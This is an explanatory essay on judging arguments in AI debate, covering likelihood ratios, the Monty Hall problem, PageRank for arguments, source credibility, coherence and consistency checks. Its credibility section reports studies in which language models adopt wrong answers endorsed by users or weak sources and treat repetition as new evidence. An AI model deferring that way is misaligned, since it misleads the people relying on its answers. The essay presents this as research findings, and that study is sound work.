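The left-hand side is the odds on the conclusion after learning the premise. The first bracket is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures the premise's force. The premise supports the conclusion if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is irrelevant if the ratio is exactly 1.

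Suppose a shopper thinks 90% of organic oranges have a sticker and 1% of other oranges do. For her, the ratio is 90. Another shopper thinks the industry puts stickers on oranges regardless of how they were grown. For him, the ratio is 1, so given his belief, he is right to call the sticker irrelevant. The two shoppers disagree about which oranges get stickers, but both understand what relevance is.

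The ratio also helps explain why some "fallacies" are good arguments. Hahn and Oaksford hold that an argument from ignorance, for example, can be strong or weak depending on its content. One such argument is that a company's accounts are correct because nobody has found an error. The ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, if the only check was a glance that would miss 95% of errors, but 20 if it was an audit that would miss only 5%.

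P(C | R) is the probability of the conclusion on the supposition that the premise is true, which is the same supposition that the student guidelines ask raters to make. In practice a listener may doubt the premise. Godden and Zenker handle this with a rule known as Jeffrey conditionalization, which averages the two possibilities:

P<sub>new</sub>(C) = P(C | R) × P<sub>new</sub>(R) + P(C | not R) × P<sub>new</sub>(not R)

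If the speaker's assertion doesn't make the listener more confident in the premise, it doesn't change her confidence in the conclusion, however relevant the premise is.

Sufficiency depends on how probable the listener finds the conclusion after hearing the argument. Godden and Zenker treat it as reaching a threshold, which varies with the context. A premise with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the probability of a conclusion from 50% to about 67%, but from 1% to only about 2%. The premise is equally relevant in both cases but could be sufficient only in the first.

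A common objection is that ordinary people don't attach exact numbers to their beliefs. Godden and Zenker reply that the numbers need only be as precise as the situation requires, and that "highly unlikely" or "more likely than not" may be enough.

### The host's choice in the Monty Hall problem

Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host, who has to avoid the car, opens door 3. If the car is behind door 1, we assume he chooses at random between the other two doors.

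| Car behind | Probability before | Probability that the host opens door 3 | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is each product divided by the total of the products, 1/2. The host is twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 as if it is behind door 1. Since the car was equally likely to be behind either door at the start, it is now twice as likely to be behind door 2, and switching to door 2 wins with probability 2/3.

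The formula above, which compares a conclusion with its negation, gives the same answer. If the car is not behind door 2, it is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 3, so the host opens door 3 with probability 1/4. The ratio is 4, which turns odds of 1 to 2 into odds of 2 to 1. For the conclusion that the car is behind door 1, the ratio is 1, so the host's choice is irrelevant to whether the contestant's first pick was right, as the correct debater claimed.

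The debater on the wrong side says that two doors are still closed and that the car is behind one of them, which amounts to saying that the car is not behind door 3. This premise is true and relevant. The probability that the car isn't behind door 3 is 1 if it is behind door 2 and 1/2 if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, which turns the odds for door 2 from 1 to 2 into even odds. The same calculation gives even odds for door 1, so someone who knew only that door 3 had no car would be right to think that switching gains nothing.

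The premise leaves out how door 3 came to be open. If the host had opened one of the other two doors without knowing where the car was, and had happened to reveal a goat, he would have been equally likely to do so whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so the odds would be even. They are uneven because he knew where the car was and had to avoid it. A rater should give the mistaken debater's premise a high score for local relevance, but lower his score for sufficiency because of the omission.

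The probabilistic account works well for evidence about where the car is, but less well for the mathematical claim that switching wins two times in three. That claim follows from the rules of the game, so a perfect reasoner who knew the rules would give it a probability of 1 from the start. No premise could raise that probability, so no argument for the claim would be relevant for her. Yet a judge who hasn't worked out the answer can clearly learn something from the correct debater's argument. Applying the ratio here would require modeling a reasoner who doesn't see everything that follows from what she knows.

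### PageRank for arguments

A search engine can't have experts rate every argument it retrieves. In *"PageRank" for Argument Relevance*, Wachsmuth, Stein and Ajjour (2017) proposed measuring global relevance without human ratings. They adapted PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, which scores a page highly if many high-scoring pages link to it. In their version, a claim scores highly if many arguments for high-scoring conclusions use it as a premise. They reasoned that authors choose their own premises but can't control who reuses their conclusions.

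A program would first extract arguments from web pages, each with a conclusion and its premises. It would then look for conclusions that serve as premises elsewhere, and draw a link from the first argument to the second wherever it found one. The score of a conclusion c on a web page d is

p̂(c) = (1 − α) × p(d) × |D| / |A| + α × Σ p̂(c<sub>i</sub>) / |P<sub>i</sub>|

The first term is the "ground relevance", where p(d) is the page's ordinary PageRank, |D| is the number of pages and |A| is the number of arguments. It raises a claim's score for appearing on an important page, even if nobody reuses the claim. The sum covers every conclusion c<sub>i</sub> that c helps to support, adding each conclusion's score divided by its number of premises |P<sub>i</sub>|. The weight α, between 0 and 1, determines how much reuse counts.

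Consider three arguments:

- The death penalty doesn't deter murder, because murder rates are no lower where courts use it.
- The state should abolish the death penalty, because it doesn't deter murder and because courts sometimes convict innocent people.
- The state should spend the money on policing instead, because the death penalty doesn't deter murder.

The arguments contain five distinct claims. If each claim has a ground relevance of 1/5 and α is 0.5, every claim starts with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. No argument uses the conclusions about abolition and policing as premises, so they stay at 0.1. The claim about deterrence gets half of the abolition score and all of the policing score, both weighted by α, which brings it to 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.1) = 0.175. The claim about innocent people ends at 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. The claim about murder rates gets the highest score, 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.175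 = 0.1875, because the one conclusion it supports also has a high score.

To score an argument, the program combines the scores of its premises. The three arguments score 0.1875, 0.3 and 0.175 if it adds them up, and 0.1875, 0.15 and 0.175 if it averages them. The argument for abolition therefore comes first under one method and last under the other. (The real program would compare only arguments about the same conclusion.)

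### The test against human rankings

Wachsmuth and colleagues tested the method on the Argument Web, a database of arguments that people had split into premises and conclusions. It gave them 31,080 distinct claims and 17,877 arguments. They had no PageRank for the source pages, so every claim began with the same score. Seven experts ranked 110 arguments for and against 32 conclusions. One conclusion was that technology has enhanced daily life. The researchers used Kendall's tau, where 1 again means perfect agreement, to compare the experts' rankings with the method's.

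Adding up the premises' PageRank scores gave an average tau of 0.28, the best result of any method. Counting the premises gave 0.19, measuring how positive their words were gave 0.12, counting how often the premises appeared in the database gave 0.10, and measuring how many words they shared with the conclusion gave 0.02. The 0.28 looks respectable for a method that ignores what the arguments mean. Pairs of experts agreed with each other at 0.36 on average, though the method was compared with the experts' combined ranking, which is easier to match than another individual's.

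It is doubtful that reuse produced this result. The program matched claims only if their wording was identical, and fewer than 4% served as a premise more than once. The result also depended on adding the premises' scores, since averaging them gave a tau of 0.02 and taking the highest gave 0.11. Addition favours arguments with more premises. For the conclusion that strawberries are the best breakfast, the experts' favourite argument quoted a nutritionist, and the database had split the quotation and her credentials into two premises. Adding the scores gave a tau of 0.82 for this conclusion, and averaging them gave −0.82. The other two arguments had one premise each, so counting premises would also have put the experts' favourite first.

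Feger and colleagues repeated the test and varied α. The match with the experts was best when α was 0, about as good as in the original study, and got worse as the weight on reuse increased. When α is 0, every claim has the same score, so adding up the scores should amount to counting premises. It is unclear why this scored higher than the 0.19 that both studies report for premise counting, though the programs may have handled ties differently. Whatever the reason, the test provides little evidence that reuse indicates relevance.

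Methods that use the arguments' content did better. Feger and colleagues measured how close each premise was in meaning to the conclusion, using GloVe, which represents words as lists of numbers based on the words they occur near. The best version reached a tau of 0.47. The same method without punctuation reached only 0.20, which suggests that 32 conclusions are too few for fine comparisons. The test also favored similarity measures, because the researchers had removed restatements of the conclusion before the ranking began. A restatement is as similar to the conclusion as possible but gives it no support.

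A further problem is that the experts were told to rank arguments by how much they contributed to the acceptance or rejection of the conclusion. This is nearly word for word the definition of local relevance, whereas PageRank was supposed to measure global relevance. The two may be nearly the same when the conclusion is itself the issue in dispute, but the test can't show whether the method picks out arguments that settle a wider debate.

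### Reuse, popularity and truth

Wachsmuth and colleagues distinguish relevance from popularity, which they say often does not reflect merit. Their method raises a claim's score only when the claim supports another, and raises it more when that conclusion is important, so it differs from counting how often people repeat a claim. A basic premise such as "human life is valuable" scores highly because many arguments about the death penalty rely on it.

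But this is still closer to popularity than to relevance in the probabilistic sense, so a high score is a better reason to check a claim than to believe it. The formula doesn't measure whether a premise makes any conclusion more likely, because Wachsmuth and colleagues deliberately left the soundness of inferences to later checks. If enough people argued that they could become geniuses because humans use only 10% of their brains, that false premise would score well. So would an irrelevant premise that many authors mistakenly thought relevant. The method also relies on authors being unable to control who reuses their claims, which is a weaker assumption now that anyone with a language model can publish many pages of arguments that rest on the same premise.

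A judge who wants the correct answer will find a rating of local relevance most useful for discarding arguments. If a premise is just as likely whether the conclusion is true or false, it gives her no reason to change her mind about the conclusion, even if she is sure the premise is true. But she should not discard the answer along with the argument, since White may be innocent even though his lawyer's only argument for his innocence is that he is a Libra.

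A reader learns less from a high relevance score than from a low one. The rater assumed that the premise was true, so it may in fact be false. The conclusion may also have been so unlikely to begin with that it remains unlikely even with one relevant premise. Or the speaker may have left out a fact that changes what the premise supports, such as the host's knowledge of where the car is in the Monty Hall problem.

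## Credibility

A listener who can't check a premise often has only the speaker's word for it. Aristotle treated the speaker's credibility (*ethos*) as one of three means of persuasion, alongside the argument itself (*logos*) and its emotional appeal (*pathos*). He thought a speaker should earn this trust through the speech, not through his existing reputation.

Wachsmuth and colleagues took from Aristotle the criterion that an argument should make its author worthy of belief. Style contributes to this, since clear writing suggests a competent author. Their 2017 survey of the field listed credibility among the dimensions that no one had yet tried to rate automatically.

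An author can seem worthy of belief for different reasons. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her car needs a new timing belt. He may sound knowledgeable, which is *apparent credibility*. He may have been right about most of the cars he has looked at, which is *source reliability*. Or he may take off the cover and show her the cracks, which is *evidential support* and should convince her even if she doesn't trust him. A person's reliability can be higher or lower than their apparent credibility. For example, an apprentice who sounds nervous may usually be right.

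The experts who rated the 304 debate-portal arguments saw only the texts, so they couldn't judge anyone's track record. They agreed less about credibility than about any of the logical dimensions. For credibility, 199 arguments got the middle score and only six got the top one. One of these six was the argument against banning water bottles, which ends with two web links, including one to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The scores don't show whether any of the experts followed the links. Across the corpus, credibility correlated at 0.54 with the acceptability of the premises and at 0.49 with the appropriateness of the language, but at only 0.39 with local sufficiency. The experts' impression of an author seems to have been related about as closely to the author's language as to whether the premises were believable.

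### When to take an expert's word

People could learn very little if they believed only what they had checked for themselves. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton therefore treated the appeal to an expert as a reasonable argument, but a provisional one. A listener may accept what the expert says unless one of six critical questions gets a bad answer:

- Is this person really an expert?
- Does the claim belong to the field the person is an expert in?
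- What exactly did the expert say, and does the claim follow from it?
- Is the expert honest and unbiased?
- Do other experts agree?
- Does the expert have evidence for the claim?

The first, second and fourth questions are about source reliability, the last is about evidential support, and none is about how the expert sounds.

The Monty Hall problem is a hard test for these questions. In September 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant told readers of *Parade* magazine that the contestant should switch. Thousands of people wrote in, and most said she was wrong. Many of those who wrote had doctorates, and some were mathematicians.

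A reader who sided with the mathematicians could have answered most of Walton's questions satisfactorily. They were experts, probability is part of mathematics, they had said plainly that the odds were even, they had no reason to lie, and they agreed with one another. Only the last question could have exposed the mistake, because many of the mathematicians gave the same reason as the debater who defends even odds, that two closed doors must be equally likely. But a reader who could see what was wrong with that reason hardly needed an expert. Her best option was to gather evidence that required no expertise, by playing the game a few dozen times with a friend and three cups.

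### How far a report should move belief

The likelihood ratio, which measures the force of a premise, can also measure the force of someone's word. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, derive it for a multiple-choice question with four options. Suppose a source is right with probability r and, when it is wrong, is equally likely to name any of the three wrong answers. If answer X is correct, the source will name X with probability r. If X is wrong, the source will name it with probability (1 − r)/3. The ratio is therefore

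3r / (1 − r)

and a listener who hears the source name X should multiply her odds on X by this number.

| How often the source is right | Ratio | Belief in X, if 25% before | Belief in X, if 5% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | 5% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 1 | 25% | 5% |
| 70% | 7 | 70% | 27% |
| 95% | 57 | 95% | 75% |

A source that is right a quarter of the time does no better than guessing, so its answer should not change how likely we think any answer is. If a source does worse than guessing, its choice is evidence against that answer. Even a good source isn't always enough. In the last column, an answer that started with a 5% probability of being right still has a one in four chance of being wrong after a source with 95% accuracy endorses it.

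The Monty Hall dispute had only two sides, so the ratio there is r / (1 − r). A reader with no view on the problem might think mathematicians get 90% of probability problems right. One letter from a mathematician then gives a ratio of 9 and should make her 90% confident that the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car. Ten letters would multiply her odds by about 3.5 billion if each writer's errors were independent of the others'. But the writers shared an intuition. If they are always all right or all wrong, ten letters count for no more than one, and she should stay at 90%.

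She would then be quite confident of a wrong answer without having made a mistake in reasoning, since a source that is right nine times in ten is wrong one time in ten. To do better, she would need to know how reliable mathematicians are on this particular problem. If only one in five gets it right at first sight, a letter in favour of even odds has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and is evidence for switching. But she could know that figure only if someone who already had the correct answer had marked the mathematicians' answers.

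### When both debaters are the same model

Source reliability is even less useful to a judge when two copies of one language model argue for opposite answers. Both copies have the same training and knowledge, so she can't prefer one as better informed. The model may know a great deal, but that doesn't help her either. A copy told to defend switching will do so whether or not switching is correct, so the fact that it defends switching has a likelihood ratio of 1.

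The two copies can still differ in how credible they sound and in how well they support their claims. When a human author sounds credible, that is some evidence of knowledge, because it takes study to write fluently about a technical subject and time to find references. Suppose that 80% of people who understand a subject use its terms correctly, but only 10% of people who don't. Correct terminology is then 8 times as likely from someone who understands the subject as from someone who doesn't. A language model can easily produce the same terminology, an assured tone and a list of references for whichever answer it has to defend. If it does so nearly every time, that ratio falls to about 1.

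Apparent credibility could still point to the correct answer if the copy defending that answer sounded more credible because it had more real evidence. But the judge would then do better to look at the evidence, which she can partly check, than at how credible the copy sounds.

### What language models find convincing

A language model may replace the human judge, so it matters which signs of credibility influence it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) made the best-known early attempt to find out in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to collect web pages on both sides. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only those texts, and recorded which side it took. They showed each pair in both orders and defined a paragraph's win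 rate as how often the model sided with it over opposing paragraphs.

Wan and colleagues had another model edit the paragraphs on the "yes" side to see what changed the win rate. They compared each edit with a harmless one that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Edits that might be expected to impress people, such as adding scientific references or making the tone more objective, had no effect or lowered the win rate. Adding a single sentence stating which question the text was about raised it substantially.

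Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance, which roughly means being on topic. A paragraph's similarity to the question predicted its win rate for every model except GPT-4, the strongest of the five. They also found little relationship between how convincing a model rated a paragraph, on a scale of 1 to 5, and how often that paragraph won.

It is less clear that the models were wrong to ignore the references. An early Claude model wrote the edits, and the added references may not have been real. The contentious questions had no agreed answers to check the models' choices against. The contrast with human readers rests on older studies of how people judge websites. *MillStone* (2025) also objects that the wording of the prompts may have strongly biased the answers. Wan and colleagues left out details such as web addresses and publication dates, so the models had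 little chance to judge the sources.

Later researchers included the source of the information in their tests. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an imaginary person's nationality. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far this shifted the model's choice. Because the people and sources were fictional, the models could rely only on general assumptions about each kind of source. The models usually preferred government sources, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All of them preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but an academic title made little difference.

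This ranking is a sensible default for someone who knows nothing else, but Schuster and colleagues could reverse it by repeating the claim from the less credible source. The models treated repetition as new evidence, much like a reader of the *Parade* letters who multiplies by 9 for each letter. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

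Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used real news outlets, which have track records. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a certain outlet had given a different figure, and asked again. A sensible reader would move further towards the figure from the more reliable outlet. Given two outlets, the models did so 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The size of the shift had a correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, so neither mattered much. Larger and newer models were better at resisting figures that would take them further from the truth, but no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

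Part of the trouble was that the models did not use the information they had about outlets' reliability. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each outlet first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with those of human rating organisations. Models that had just given a rating also took more account of reliability, but the correlation with the outlets' real reliability was still only 0.09.

Guo and colleagues stated the source's accuracy in the prompt, so they could compare models with the formula above without needing to know what each model believed about the source. By the formula, raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds on the suggested answer by about 360. It multiplied them by about 4 for Qwen 3.5 2B and about 1.5 for Gemma 4 E2B, both small models. Both moved towards the suggestion even when told that the source was never right. Adding "My dog thinks the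 answer is (X)" to the prompt also raised their odds on X by a factor of seven or more on average. By the formula, a factor of seven is justified only for a source that is right about 70% of the time.

These are very small models, and the most capable ones do better. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, retested two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude 5 models on questions they had already answered correctly, adding an endorsement of a plausible wrong answer to the prompt. The models adopted that answer more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose. When the user and an apparently more reliable source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to choose the source's.

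Shapira and colleagues told their models how reliable an outlet was, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues, whose newest model was GPT-5, made theirs recall it. This may explain why the findings seem to conflict, since models could have become good at using a reliability figure while still being poor at recalling one. The results also vary with the task. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models that had to choose between conflicting summaries, measurements and forecasts followed the more recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit information about reliability.

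A debate judge should respond to a statement that a source is reliable if the statement is true, but a debater can write that statement too. Making the judge harder to persuade is not an obvious fix, because a judge that resists everything will also reject corrections it should accept. Shapira and colleagues tested models on a set of claims, half of them true and half false. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% of the claims that came from the user, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted only 27% of those from a source described as trustworthy, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions that made models defer less to the user also made them defer less to trustworthy sources.

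### Checking citations

Citations are the one sign of credibility that a judge can turn into evidence, by looking them up. Counting them doesn't provide that evidence. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared how people and four model judges chose between pairs of answers. Both preferred answers with more diverse citations, but the models' preference was stronger, at 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The number of citations had mixed effects, and for one model an answer with more citations was 12.8 percentage points less likely to win. The 2024 finding that references don't help therefore no longer holds in general, although the result depends on which feature of the citations one measures.

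Some automatic measures of citation quality are also based only on how a passage reads. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) uses a language model to score how convincing a cited passage is from 1 to 5, based on criteria that include tone, style, objectivity and richness of evidence. The researchers first hide all the names in the passage so that the model's prior knowledge doesn't bias the score. This is a reasonable way to measure how trustworthy a text sounds, but a well-written fabrication could score highly, and hiding the names removes the information a reader would need to find out who wrote the passage.

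Checking a citation properly takes several steps, starting with whether the cited work exists and then whether it supports the claim. In some debate experiments, a program helps the judge by marking quotations that match the text. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes invented and misattributed references as a receding but unsolved problem, and points out that a system that cites flawlessly still depends on trustworthy sources.

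The check is more useful to the judge when the wrong side is less likely to pass it. Suppose both debaters attach a citation to every claim. The presence of citations then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence for either side. Suppose also that a debater with the correct answer can find a real passage supporting his main claim 90% of the time, and one with a wrong answer can do so 30% of the time. A citation that passes the check then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the judge's confidence in that debater's answer from 50% to 75%. On a subject where real sources support both sides equally often, the check would remove invented citations but wouldn't help the judge identify the correct answer.

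A citation can pass both stages and still be weak. For example, Wan and colleagues collected a Reuters article on aspartame in which the secretary general of the International Sweeteners Association calls a cancer agency's review unscientific. A debater could quote her accurately, and the judge would find the quotation in the cited article. The judge would still have to ask Walton's fourth question, about bias, because the association represents the industry that sells sweeteners.

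A source with no such interest may still be wrong. The debater who defends even odds in the Monty Hall problem could quote one of the letters of 1990. The letter is real, a mathematician with nothing to gain wrote it, and it supports exactly what the debater claims. The judge would have to check the mathematician's reasoning to find the mistake.

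## Consistency

A judge who can't follow a debater's reasoning can still notice when his claims contradict one another. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her car still has its original timing belt, then says he replaced the belt last year. Even if she knows nothing about engines, she can tell that at least one of those statements is false.

Contradictions are easiest to spot within a single argument, as when a council candidate claims that the town has no money left this year and that its savings can pay for a stadium. Contradictions across turns of a conversation are harder to spot because the listener has to remember what the speaker said earlier. Speakers may also change their minds between turns. A debater contradicts himself if he keeps relying on both claims, but not if he admits a mistake by openly withdrawing one.

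A speaker can also contradict facts that his listeners already accept. Suppose a witness says he recognised White by the light of a full moon, but the calendar shows a new moon that night. His testimony may be consistent in itself, and the conflict appears only when someone checks the calendar. The judge needs some outside knowledge here, so checking consistency comes close to checking whether a premise is acceptable. (Researchers also call a model consistent if it gives the same verdict after two arguments swap places, but that is a property of a rater rather than of a speaker's claims.)

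### Conflict-free and admissible sets

Computer scientists who study argumentation often ignore the content of arguments. The framework that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995 represents only which arguments attack which others. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in the set attacks a member of the set. It is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument in return.

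Consider three arguments about the Monty Hall problem:

- **Even odds:** staying wins half the time, because two doors are still closed and they are equally likely to hide the car.
- **Careful host:** the two doors are not equally likely, because the host had to avoid the car.
- **Same goat:** it makes no difference what the host knew, because the contestant sees the same goat either way.

"Careful host" attacks "even odds", and "same goat" attacks "careful host". The only conflict-free set with more than one member is "even odds" together with "same goat". This set is admissible because "same goat" counters the only attack on "even odds". "Careful host" is not admissible by itself because it does not counter the attack from "same goat".

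The admissible position is therefore the wrong one. This changes if someone adds a fourth argument, which says that the host's knowledge does matter because he is twice as likely to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2. The new argument attacks "same goat", and nothing attacks it. "Careful host" and the new argument now form an admissible set, while "even odds" and "same goat" no longer do. Admissibility depends on which arguments people have put forward, so a false position can be admissible because nobody has thought of the right objection.

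### What a contradiction proves

If two claims on any subject contradict each other, at least one of them is false, though the judge can't determine which from the contradiction alone. The absence of a contradiction doesn't prove that the claims are true, because consistent claims can all be false, like the claims about the fingerprints, the hidden camera and the confession in the case against White.

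Suppose the debater who defends even odds admits that the contestant's first pick is right one time in three, but still says that staying with it wins half the time. Staying wins exactly when the first pick is right. Over 300 games, the first claim implies about 100 wins for staying and the second about 150, so they can't both be true.

He may reply that the chance rose from one in three to one half when the host opened a door, but counting games shows that it didn't. The host opens a door in all 300 games and never moves the car, so if the first pick was right in 100 games before he opened a door, it is still right in the same 100 afterwards.

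The debater could also give up the other claim and say that the first pick is right half the time. His claims would then be consistent, but he would have to explain why a door picked blindly from three hides the car more often than either of the others, and few judges would accept that it does.

If nobody asks about the first pick, none of this comes up, and the debater can say that the two closed doors are equally likely and that staying and switching each win half of the 300 games. These claims are consistent, so a rater who scored only consistency would have to give both debaters the same mark.

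A lack of contradictions can still be evidence if someone has looked for them, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was.

### Coherence and truth

Philosophers have asked whether coherence, a stronger property than consistency, could indicate truth. On a common account, claims are *coherent* if they support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum of money the next day. Each claim is more likely to be true if the others are.

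Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that greater coherence does not make a set of beliefs more likely to be true. Adding a belief that explains the others can make the set more coherent, but it cannot raise the probability that every belief in the set is true, because the new belief could also be false.

The encyclopedia illustrates this with an animal called Tweety. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly, which is odd because most birds can. Rick then says that Tweety is a penguin, which makes the three claims fit together well.

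As an invented example, suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals in a zoo. Of the 400 birds, 40 can't fly, and 30 of those 40 are penguins. Of the other 600 animals, 560 can't fly. The table uses the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence, which divides the probability that all the claims are true by what it would be if the claims were independent. A value above 1 means that the claims support one another.

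| Claims about Tweety | Shogenji's measure | Probability that all are true | Probability given independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, can't fly | 0.17 | 4% | 30% |
| Bird, can't fly, penguin | 4.2 | 3% | 75% |

The first two columns of numbers bear out Klein and Warfield, since coherence goes up while the probability goes down. The last column is the reply that Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson made in 2002. We know more than the three claims, because we also know that three people made them, and a calculation should use all the evidence. Let a<sub>i</sub> be the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the claims are false. Let x be how likely a witness is to make a claim if it is false, divided by how likely he is to make it if it is true. For independent and equally reliable witnesses, Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give the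 formula

P(all true, given the reports) = a<sub>0</sub> / (a<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>x² + …)

If x is 1/10, as in the table, Rick's report raises the probability of the whole story from 30% to 75%, because an independent witness would be unlikely to mention by chance the one animal that explains the other two reports.

In a debate, though, all three claims usually come from the same speaker. If a debater has said that Tweety is a bird that can't fly and the judge looks doubtful, he can add that Tweety is a penguin whether or not that is true. His addition is then no evidence that Tweety is a penguin, and the probability of the whole story falls from 30% to 23%, as Klein and Warfield would expect. Their argument is therefore a good objection to trusting a single speaker because his story is coherent, though it is a poor objection to trusting independent witnesses who agree.

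Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, gives a different reply. He argues that we should ask whether a particular belief is more likely to be true as part of the more coherent set, rather than whether the whole set is. Only 10% of the zoo's birds can't fly, but none of its penguins can, so the belief that Tweety can't fly is more likely to be true in the larger set, which adds that Tweety is a penguin. This is correct, but it helps only someone who already has a reason to believe that Tweety is a penguin.

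### The impossibility results

Later philosophers tested coherence under more favourable conditions by assuming that each witness has some credibility, because agreement can't create evidence from nothing. If each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 1, their combined ratio is also 1. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* recounts how Michael Huemer published an early proof of this in 1997 and took it to refute the coherence theory. He later rejected two of the proof's assumptions. In his view, a report lacks credibility of its own if it provides no support when the other witness doesn't corroborate it. Agreement can create support under this definition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he hasn't shown that it must.

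Bovens and Hartmann asked whether more coherent claims are always more likely to be true when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. They showed that the following four assumptions can't all hold:

- coherence is a property of a whole set of claims;
- it depends only on how probable the claims and their combinations are;
- any two sets can be ranked by coherence;
- other things being equal, a more coherent set deserves more confidence.

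Their proof compares two sets of three claims. The first four columns of numbers give the probabilities before any witness reports, and the last two give the probability that all three claims are true after three witnesses have reported them.

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | After reports, x = 1/2 | After reports, x = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 17% | 61% |
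| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 15% | 65% |

Set A is more likely to be true than set B if the witnesses are poor, but less likely if they are good. Set B started with a 70% chance of having exactly two false claims. This matters a lot if the witnesses are poor but hardly at all if they are good, because good witnesses rarely make two false reports out of three. A measure of coherence has to rank the sets without taking into account how good the witnesses are, so ranking either set higher will be wrong for some witnesses. Rating the sets equally coherent is wrong for both good and poor witnesses.

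Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, reached a similar result with only two witnesses who say the same thing. In his model, each witness either always tells the truth or picks an answer at random, and nobody knows which. If h is the probability of the claim beforehand and r is the probability that a witness is truthful, the probability of the claim after both reports is

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

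Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, 40 of them women. In one case, two witnesses both name Mary. In another, both say only that a woman did it.

| Probability that each witness is truthful | Both name Mary | Both say it was a woman |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 41% |
| 50% | 99% | 89% |

Two people who are guessing will rarely both pick Mary, so if truthful witnesses are common, agreement on Mary is strong evidence. If truthful witnesses are very rare, the agreement is more likely to be a coincidence, and the vaguer claim is safer. Shogenji's measure always ranks the reports that name Mary as more coherent, so it is wrong when truthful witnesses are very rare, and a measure with the opposite ranking would be wrong when they are common. In this setting, only measures that give every agreeing pair the same score avoid both errors, and they can't be used to compare such pairs.

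Critics have mostly objected to what these proofs hold equal. Olsson compares a claim that has a prior probability of 1% with one that has 40%, which some consider unfair. He replies that one can't hold the prior probability fixed because, on measures such as Shogenji's, it is part of what makes claims coherent. The objection doesn't affect Bovens and Hartmann's example, because both of their sets have a prior probability of 5%. One could hold more things equal, but Olsson warns in his encyclopedia entry that this could make coherence indicate truth by definition. Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked.

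Coherence still has some value despite these results. The encyclopedia reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost every established measure, greater coherence usually came with greater probability. It also notes that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs. Coherence thus seems a fair rule of thumb for independent witnesses, but a debate judge can't assume that one debater's claims are independent of each other.

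### Finding errors without an answer key

Contradictions are especially useful for finding errors where nobody can check the answers directly. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for them in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, so at least one evaluation must be wrong, even if the engine plays better than any human. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to his criminal record.

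The bail case differs from the other two because it depends on the researchers' rule that a worse record should not help a defendant. Most people would accept this rule, but someone who rejected it could deny that the system had made an error. The chess engine's evaluations contradict each other whatever anyone thinks about chess strategy.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and its mistakes reveal little about current models, but the method is still in use. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Tramèr and others measured the size of a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each team in a cup final a 60% chance of winning. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first team wins, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the other team. It would spend $1.20 and get back $1, losing 20 cents whichever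 team won.

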